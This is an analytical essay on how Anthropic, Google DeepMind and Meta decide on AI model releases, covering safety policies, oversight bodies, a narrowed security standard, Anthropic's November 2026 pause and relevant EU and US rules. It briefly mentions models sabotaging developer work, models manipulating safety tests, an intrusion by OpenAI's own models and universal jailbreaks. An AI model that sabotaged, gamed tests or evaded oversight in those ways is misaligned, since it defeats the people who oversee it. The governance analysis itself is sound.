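At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate can approve a launch alone. Anthropic's rules involve both the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains these rules. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that sabotages its developer's work.

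### Who assesses the risk and who approves it

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors, receive the report and the criticism after those two have decided.

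| Decision | Chief executive and officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an ordinary Risk Report | Decide | Learns afterwards | Learns afterwards |
| Approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Approve | Must also approve | Must also approve |
| Change the policy | Propose | Approves | Advises |
| Choose outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Not specified | Advises | Must approve |

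Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, but it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to do so after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so staff could be using the model for a month before outsiders read about it.

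The officer also approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy a model. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, so this approval power may not amount to a veto. At NASA, a dispute of this kind would go up to the next level of management with both sides' reasons in writing. Anthropic could send it to the board in the same way.

Some of the officer's other powers don't depend on the chief executive's agreement. The officer interprets the policy, checks major contracts against it and monitors whether the work gets enough resources. The officer can also require an outside review of a Risk Report on a "highly capable" model by judging that the public version leaves out too much for readers to assess the risk. The chief executive, the board and the Trust can each do the same.

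A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the overall rate of AI progress. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the second test would not be met if progress would otherwise have halved and AI tools only restored the old rate. The threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory, so whoever words it has some control over how much scrutiny the company gets.

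### How staff report breaches

Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the recipients include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, keep a record and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets an update every quarter and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

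A March 2026 update added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might break the policy (Anthropic, 2026). That should help employees who have doubts but not enough evidence for a formal complaint.

The complaint process has a gap because the officer decides what the policy means, and many complaints would depend on the meaning of a phrase such as "strong argument". The process has a rule for complaints against the officer but no equivalent for complaints against the chief executive. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

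Until July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions, because some details are both important to the assessment and highly sensitive. This protects secrets as the company grows, but it also means fewer employees can check the full evidence for mistakes.

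### An officer with another job

Both people known to have served as Responsible Scaling Officer were co-founders with senior technical jobs. Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer, oversaw the policy in its first year. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, when Anthropic was also looking for a head of responsible scaling to help with the work.

A chief science officer who approves releases is judging models that his own colleagues built, and he has his own reasons to want them to succeed, including a founder's stake in the company's value. Critics see the same conflict when a security chief reports to a chief information officer, but here one person holds both the executive role and the oversight role.

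The arrangement also has advantages. Kaplan understands how the models are trained, so research staff would find it hard to mislead him, and in Aghion and Tirole's terms a well-informed approver has more real authority. A co-founder is also harder to dismiss than a hired compliance officer. But these advantages help only if he is willing to stop a model, and Anthropic has not published how many releases an officer has refused or delayed. A full-time officer who had no research duties and whom only the board could remove would have a clearer incentive to object, but would need direct access to test results to match Kaplan's knowledge.

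The policy does not specify whom the security chief or the testing teams report to. In at least one case, the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, the testers advised the people who run research.

The security team has had a more direct role in everyday engineering. In October 2024, Anthropic set out plans, which it called non-binding, for the team to review changes to its computing infrastructure and for a council of executives to oversee security. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to explain in its annual reports how management and the board oversee cybersecurity, which may reveal whom the security chief reports to.

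### The Trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The Trust can block a decision directly only when a Risk Report relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, because such a report needs the Trust's approval. Otherwise its main influence comes from choosing directors.

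Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, set out how this fits with shareholders' rights. The company created five classes of common stock and put only one on sale, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, while the Trust elects most of the board.

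New shareholders therefore can't force a launch by voting out the managers who delayed it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's announced appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, fits that description. Trustees without technical training can ask good questions, but they will depend on outside reviewers to judge whether a safety argument is sound.

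### The security standard before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower version eight days later. The standard, part of a set of safeguards called ASL-3, describes which thieves the company must be able to keep away from a model's weights. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

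Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it in the policy's changelog. The safeguards were meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. The company thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's refusals on almost any subject, than through theft. It added that so few employees could steal the weights that these employees made little difference to the risk. The standard also applied to models that could automate AI research, but the main danger from those models was that they would commit sabotage, which does not require theft.

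Critics, including Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of lowering its standard just before it had to meet it. The timing supports them, because Anthropic had issued the previous version of the policy only six weeks earlier, when its argument about jailbreaks would have been just as good. Microsoft's rules for its bug bar prohibited this kind of change.

The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Theft may be rarer than a jailbreak, but a thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not take it back. The risk also depends on how many employees could steal the weights, and the changelog gives no number. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a theft would be about 0.5% a year with 50 such employees and nearly 5% with 500.

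Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time said that if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic could instead have kept the older standard, admitted any shortfall and described its temporary measures. That would have been closer to a risk acceptance, with the weakness on record. Outsiders don't know whether Opus 4 would have failed the older standard. If the model would have passed, Anthropic could have avoided the suspicion by changing the wording after the release.

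The current policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers protect their models even from malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

### What happened to the promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", whatever its competitors did. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are now in the industry part. When it announced the change, the company said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026).

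Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own models, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. When a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

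These conditions do not cover the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Amodei describes the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart. In April, after readers asked about the new wording, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The old promise was less binding than many people thought, since the company could always revise it and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitment.

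Roger Dearnaley put numbers on the argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If a company thinks there is an 80% chance of a good outcome when it builds advanced AI quickly, and only 60% when somebody else does, then by its own estimate, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but every company can believe this about itself. If three companies each think they are the careful one, at least two are wrong, but all three keep racing.

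In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Amodei's "race to the top", the idea that a leading company can raise safety standards by example. He considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks its example does not make up for the faster race. Amodei replies that responsible practices spread because they help a company recruit, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

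The change also affects Anthropic's own safety staff. Under the old promise, a tester who found a safeguard inadequate could point to a rule the company had set in advance. Now the tester may have to persuade the chief executive and the officer that the risk outweighs the benefits of going ahead, including keeping up with competitors. Product and research leaders usually know more about those benefits than a tester does.

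In return, Anthropic agreed to publish more. It sets public goals for its safety work and grades its own progress, and each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that this lets the company warn that the industry's risks are unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. The board and the Trust also gain a veto if that decision depends heavily on comparisons with competitors. The veto doesn't apply if the chief executive and the officer conclude that the absolute risk is low, so much depends on how well Anthropic's staff can measure that risk.

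### How much weight a risk assessment can bear

A Risk Report can be good enough for the models it covers and still be a poor basis for releasing much stronger ones, because an argument that a model is too weak to do serious damage does not carry over to a stronger one. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that a safety argument may at first rely heavily on a model's limitations, but expects later arguments to need evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the model's willingness to deceive. It also warns that models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests, which would make that evidence harder to trust.

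Anthropic has had trouble measuring what its models can do. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. In 2024 it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best answer. Such mistakes make a model look weaker than it is, so they favour release.

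The timing of outside reviews limits their influence on particular decisions. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve a Risk Report. Outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but that would still be too late to inform the initial approval. Reviewers could have more influence if they saw the draft while internal experts were still debating it.

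The rules give reviewers some independence. Neither a reviewing organization nor the people who carry out the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and reviewers can publish their criticism as long as they leave out confidential details. Together, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic withholds for legal reasons, so they can tell readers whether the parts missing from the public version matter.

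### The November 2026 delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had slowed down at several stages of its work. It had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this, whereas OpenAI's August pause had followed an intrusion by its own models.

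Anthropic also restricted existing models in two ways. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

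Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve the capabilities of later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei presented this experiment as a first step towards preventing AI systems from building better versions of themselves without human guidance.

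The pretraining delay looks more like the chief executive's choice than the result of a safety team's authority. The policy's conditions for a compulsory delay do not seem to have applied, since by Amodei's account Anthropic had no long lead over its competitors. He had also argued for slowing down in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He explained that "we" had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had. The security team or the officer could have judged the existing standard too low, but the announcement credits neither. The delay seems to have depended on the company's leader, as Bill Gates's halt at Microsoft did in 2002.

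The pause in general releases is better evidence of a working launch gate. Amodei wrote that "we found" the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, which suggests that staff compared them with a standard and that the result delayed a product. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic published the standard and named the person who could have waived it.

Outside pressure may have contributed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition of critics had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic may already have decided on the delay by then. Commercial pressure appeared to weigh against a delay. Mowshowitz had concluded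 from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it could not use AI to speed up its research.

The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Weekend rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price. If investors keep reacting this calmly, a safety team's request for a delay will be easier to grant, but a one-day rise is weak evidence of how they would react to a six-month delay.

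The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much these measures would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of only two to three days for the pretraining delay, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. That is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues and still produces much of the progress.

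The waiting period could matter more if Anthropic applied it to every model. Lifland estimates that 14 days per model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the whole industry would postpone them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, so the waits would total at most 84 days.

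The value of the delay depends on more than its length, because Anthropic wanted the time for repairs. According to Nolan, the company had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. More staff could give the safety and security teams more real authority, since they would have time to investigate instead of relying on what the model's developers tell them, but the company's leaders can move those people back.

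Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, or whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training. One reply was that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose such a public false claim. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture may also be able to check, because Anthropic has given them what it calls "employee-like access".

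Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He did not say how much progress would be enough. If Anthropic required the security chief and the alignment leads to confirm in writing that the weights and the training plan met a standard set in November, their teams could block the next model. Without such a rule, they can advise Amodei to wait, but he can start the run anyway.

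## Google DeepMind and Meta: review councils and reviews run by product teams

Google and Meta launch far more products than models, and each company has separate processes for reviewing models and products. A committee at Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's Gemini models, approves new model releases. At Meta, one executive can approve a model release. Since 2025, Meta's product teams and software have taken over much of the risk review of ordinary product launches.

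### Google's councils

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Staff test how close a new model is to these levels before its first release outside Google. If the model reaches one, they must write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

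This is a launch gate, and whoever controls it decides on the launch rather than advising. But the framework doesn't say which function that is. Its governance section is three sentences long and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the version's stricter security standard but calls the governance section thin.

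Other Google documents are more specific. The February 2025 version (Google DeepMind, 2025) named three councils as examples of bodies that could approve the company's response when a model neared a critical level. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes two more bodies.

| Body | Who sits on it | Its part in a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum (Google DeepMind) | Google's report does not list the members | Approves model releases |
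| Responsibility and Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | In 2025, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and Helen King, a senior director of responsibility | Reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety results and decided on its release |
| AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | In 2025, led by co-founder Shane Legg | Recommends safety measures; could approve responses under the 2025 framework |
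| Trust & Safety Compliance Council (Google) | Not named in the 2025 framework | Could approve responses under the 2025 framework |
| AGI Futures Council (Google and Alphabet) | Google's senior management and directors of its parent company, Alphabet | Advises the board and management on long-term risks and opportunities |

It is unclear whether the Launch Review forum works alongside the Responsibility and Safety Council or has replaced it as the body that approves releases. The most senior group, the AGI Futures Council, has no stated power over any individual model, whereas OpenAI's board committee can halt a release.

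After a model leaves DeepMind, Google puts the applications built on it through separate expert risk reviews and launch forums, which may catch a problem that appears only when Gemini can use a browser. Google's company-wide security infrastructure protects the model's weights, and testers try to break into that infrastructure. The framework recommends a level of protection for each critical capability, but it doesn't give the security team its own vote on the release.

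Google can also accept security below the recommended level if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. When deciding whether safeguards against misuse are good enough, it can consider that a rival's equally capable model has fewer safeguards. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's framework does not call for extra approval when a decision relies heavily on such comparisons.

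The framework is stricter about internal deployment in one respect. If a model reaches a capability level for automating AI research or evading human oversight, the governance function must accept the risk before staff use the model for dangerous purposes, such as building internal security infrastructure. The rule does not apply to further training, so developers could keep making the model more capable even if the governance function had refused a use of it.

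### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, a short report on a model's testing and limits. Within days it opened the model to free users of the Gemini app. Fortune (2025) reported that critics accused the company of breaking promises it made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, was disappointed that several leading developers had let their safety reports fall behind their releases.

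Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a detailed technical report when it made the final version fully available. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, had already told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and had tested the model's safety beforehand.

Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Bankston called its safety information "meager". In the card's introduction, Google promised further reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, the introduction no longer included that promise. The technical report came out in June with the general release.

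The delay shows that publishing a safety report was not a condition of launch, but Google may still have done its internal review in March. According to the updated model card, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the model's test results and made release decisions. Outsiders had no way to check whether this review had happened while the public was already using the model.

The framework in force at the time would not have stopped the release either. It required a governance body to approve a safety case before "general availability" of a model that had reached a critical level. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached one, and it labeled the model experimental. A rule that depends on general availability is weak if the company can release the same model to a mass audience under another label. Microsoft's exemption for public betas had a similar weakness.

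Google's June report disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks, an early warning that a successor might soon reach the critical level. The framework called for a response plan in this case, although the finding did not mean that the model was too dangerous to release. The public learned of this about 12 weeks after the model's release.

Version 3.1 partly closes the gap. Google must now assess a new frontier model before its first external release, whatever the company calls it, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. The framework still doesn't require a public report before launch, but Google's practice has improved. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which compares the model with the critical levels. The UK's AI Security Institute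 had early access, and outside evaluators including Apollo Research assessed the model.

### Who decides at Meta

Meta's current rules come from its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The framework gives most of the authority to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They assign a model's risk level before safeguards, and either can then ask for more tests, demand better safeguards or approve the release.

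The director works for the Chief AI Officer. Elsewhere, the framework requires the officer's approval for a deployment, so the director may not be able to approve one alone. The officer apparently can, and the framework has no procedure for handling the director's objections. The director therefore has a large role in preparing the decision but no clear power to block a deployment.

In 2025 Meta made Alexandr Wang Chief AI Officer and head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its models. Whoever holds both jobs approves launches and is also responsible for the product. The framework requires the officer to give the director enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk assessment, which is useful, but the officer is also the person best placed to judge whether he has done so.

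Some of Meta's tests have fixed pass marks, which limit the officer's discretion if he leaves them alone. For cyberattacks, staff first give a model simple hacking challenges and allow it ten attempts at each. If it solves at least 75% of any category this way, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and will not release it as planned until it has been through harder tests. If every challenge in a category were equally difficult, a model with a 13% chance of success on each attempt would reach the mark, because its chance of at least one success in ten is

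1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

The mark is therefore easy to trigger. Meta's example of a standard for safeguards against biological weapons is easier to pass. On one test, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary conditions, but only 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around its refusals. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them, and it also requires other evidence.

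Meta keeps some of the tests secret from the teams that train its models, so they cannot train the models to pass them. Outside the AI division, a compliance group periodically reviews how the company manages risk and the board oversees compliance, but individual models don't need approval from either. Employees can report breaches anonymously, but every report ultimately goes to the Chief AI Officer, the director and the compliance group. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework does not require a board member to receive complaints about the officer.

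Meta also promises to publish a report on the risks of each frontier release, with reasons for its decision. It can try the model on a limited percentage of users before publishing the report, but it must do a preliminary assessment if the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones. Fortune noted in 2025 that critics had found the safety report for Llama 4, an earlier Meta model, short and lacking in detail. Their criticism of the published report is not evidence that Meta's own reviewers objected to the release.

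### Moving product reviews to teams and software

For years, staff outside the product team reviewed changes to Meta products such as Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and society, and the team could not launch a change without their approval. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an instant decision. The system identifies the risks and lists requirements, and the team checks that it has met them before launching. Human review is no longer the default, but a person reviews the project if it raises new risks or the team asks for more advice. The team that wants to launch a feature therefore supplies the facts behind the decision and confirms its own compliance.

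Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that it would keep human experts for "novel and complex issues". But according to the internal documents, Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. This doesn't mean Meta went ahead, and the public still doesn't know how many cases in these areas go to a person.

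Former employees objected mainly to the product teams' incentives. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not judged mainly on privacy. He said self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. An anonymous former executive expected products to launch faster with less scrutiny and opposition, making harm more likely. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director, thought automation could help Meta move quickly without losing quality, but that people would still have to check the system.

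Harbath has a point, because reviewers who read everything have little time for the cases that matter. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them seriously risky, and human reviewers read them all and catch 14 of the risky ones. Suppose that after automation they read only 100 changes and, with more time for each, catch 90% of the risky ones they see. If the software catches none by itself, the reviewers catch more than before only if at least 16 of the 20 risky changes reach them. If only 10 reach them, they catch 9, which is 5 fewer than before.

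The review then depends on whether the team's answers to the questionnaire show that a project is risky. A team that doesn't understand a privacy risk may honestly describe its project as routine, and a team that does understand the risk has a reason to understate it. Human reviewers who rely on the team's description face the same problem, but they can ask questions that aren't on the form.

Meta's 2026 framework refers to a mandatory company-wide risk review for new launches, which "verifies implementation prior to launch". The framework does not specify whether a person or a system does this. Frontier models have their own approval process, so the 2025 change probably matters most for features that offer an existing model to a new group of users.

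### Attaullah Baig's lawsuit

Attaullah Baig, who describes himself as WhatsApp's former head of security, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleges that the company ignored serious weaknesses and fired him for reporting them. He says about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data. Meta was already under a 2020 federal order to protect users' privacy.

The complaint describes a security leader who could warn his superiors but not make them act. According to CyberScoop, Baig wrote requirements for a system to classify and handle data in line with the order. He alleges that his supervisor "consistently ignored these concerns" and told him to work on less critical tasks. In August and September 2022, he brought executives together to discuss the risks and the shortage of security staff. *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) lists defendants including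 two directors of engineering, WhatsApp's head of engineering, the head of WhatsApp, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

Baig eventually wrote to Zuckerberg and said he had also gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Meta fired him less than two months later, in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). Meta denies retaliating and says it fired him for poor performance. It also says his claims distort its security work and disputes that he was WhatsApp's head of security.

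The dispute over Baig's title affects how to interpret the case. If he ran security for WhatsApp, the company would not let its own security chief fix its product. If he was one manager among several, more senior security staff may have looked at the same weaknesses and chosen other priorities for good reasons. A written risk acceptance, signed by an executive who knew about the engineers' access, would help show which account is more accurate.

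Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case on 23 March 2026 but allowed Baig to try again. She found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported securities violations or fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). According to Kim's *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (2026), the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law he relied on, did not protect his reports of security weaknesses because they did not concern internal accounting controls.

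Baig has since filed a fourth version of his complaint. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta asked the judge to dismiss it permanently, arguing that it repeats rejected theories and still doesn't show that the managers accused of retaliating knew about his protected reports. The judge does not appear to have ruled on that request. The March ruling was about which reports the law protects. It didn't decide whether WhatsApp was insecure or whether Baig's managers should have listened to him.

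Baig's warnings, like Andrew Harris's at Microsoft, were about a service that was already running, so even a strict review of new releases would not have let him stop anything.

### A distant council or a review inside the product

Meta's automated review is faster than any council because a team can get an answer as soon as it submits the form. That speed is useful for a small change to a menu, but it matters less for a frontier model, which takes months to build. There is no sign that Google's councils slowed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company released before it had finished documenting it.

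A product team knows its own feature better than a council does, including, for example, that a harmless-looking setting will expose users' locations. Central reviewers know more about other teams' mistakes, and someone who has seen three features leak locations will ask whether the fourth does too. Meta's software could also learn from past cases, but only those where someone noticed the problem.

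The main weakness of review inside the product is its lack of independence. Like a security champion, an engineer who fills in Meta's questionnaire works for a manager with a deadline. Google's councils are further from product managers, but that does not make them independent of the company's interest in launching. The chief operating officer who co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, for example, had to consider the whole division's plans. Meta's Chief AI Officer is well informed and can act quickly, but is the least independent of these reviewers.

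A company could use quick reviews inside product teams and have independent staff check a sample of them, as Meta says it does with its audits. In the earlier example, if 16 of the 20 risky changes reached a person, the other four would be among the 900 that the software approved. Auditors who reread a random 5% of those 900 would find at least one of the four in only about 19% of months. To have an even chance of finding one, they would need to reread about 16%, or 143 changes a month. It would be better for them to choose the changes that affect children, sensitive data or a model's safeguards, and to read those before the launch, while the team can still change the product.

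## What laws and governance proposals require of internal safety functions

No general law on frontier AI specifies who must approve a release, so Google can rely on councils and Meta on a single executive. Since 2025 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules on how developers manage risk internally, but none of these rules requires that a named person or team be able to stop a launch. An OpenAI board committee can halt a launch under agreements that apply only to OpenAI.

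### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Developers can also show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, commits signatories to "clearly define responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models". It divides the work into four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each:

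- **Oversight** goes to a board committee or another independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risk goes to executives who run research or products, because their work creates it.
- **Support and monitoring**, which includes conducting risk assessments, goes to an executive who does not also run research or products.
- **Assurance**, which means telling the board whether the whole process is adequate, goes to someone such as a head of internal audit.

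The Commission presumes that a company meets this part of the Code if it follows the suggested structure, but a company can choose a different structure and justify it. Companies that sign the Code must also give the people in the structure enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Separating monitoring from research would be a change at some developers. OpenAI's safety teams report to a vice president who also has research duties, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has also been its chief science officer. Either company may have given the monitoring role to a different executive, so neither arrangement necessarily departs from the Code. But if that executive had to borrow testers from the head of research, the role would be mostly nominal.

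Signatories to the Code also commit that they "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, and they must improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. The company writes the criteria, which must include a safety margin, and judges whether the model meets them. The Code doesn't specify who in the company makes that judgement. OpenAI's chief executive could therefore reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice without breaching the Code, as long as the company could justify its conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

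Signatories must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report explaining how they decided to proceed. The office normally receives it by the day of release, with only the redactions that national security laws require. OpenAI's report on Astra should therefore contain more detail about the decision than the public system card does. But the Code does not explicitly require a company to report objections from its safety staff.

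Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and order recalls. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An executive who opposes a launch can point out that the company may have to defend it to a regulator. How much that worries colleagues depends partly on the regulator's capacity. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission in 2025 to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

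### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws put most of their duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law leaves the choice of practices to the company, so a framework that gave every decision to the chief executive could satisfy it.

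SB 53 makes a company's own rules enforceable, so if a framework gave the safety team a veto, ignoring the veto would break state law. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive reject advice, so doing that would not be a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise little. Google DeepMind's framework has only three sentences on governance, which would be hard to violate. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still narrow a security standard eight days before a launch, as it did in 2025.

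The fines are small relative to revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The smallest company covered takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 18 hours of its revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days of any company's revenue.

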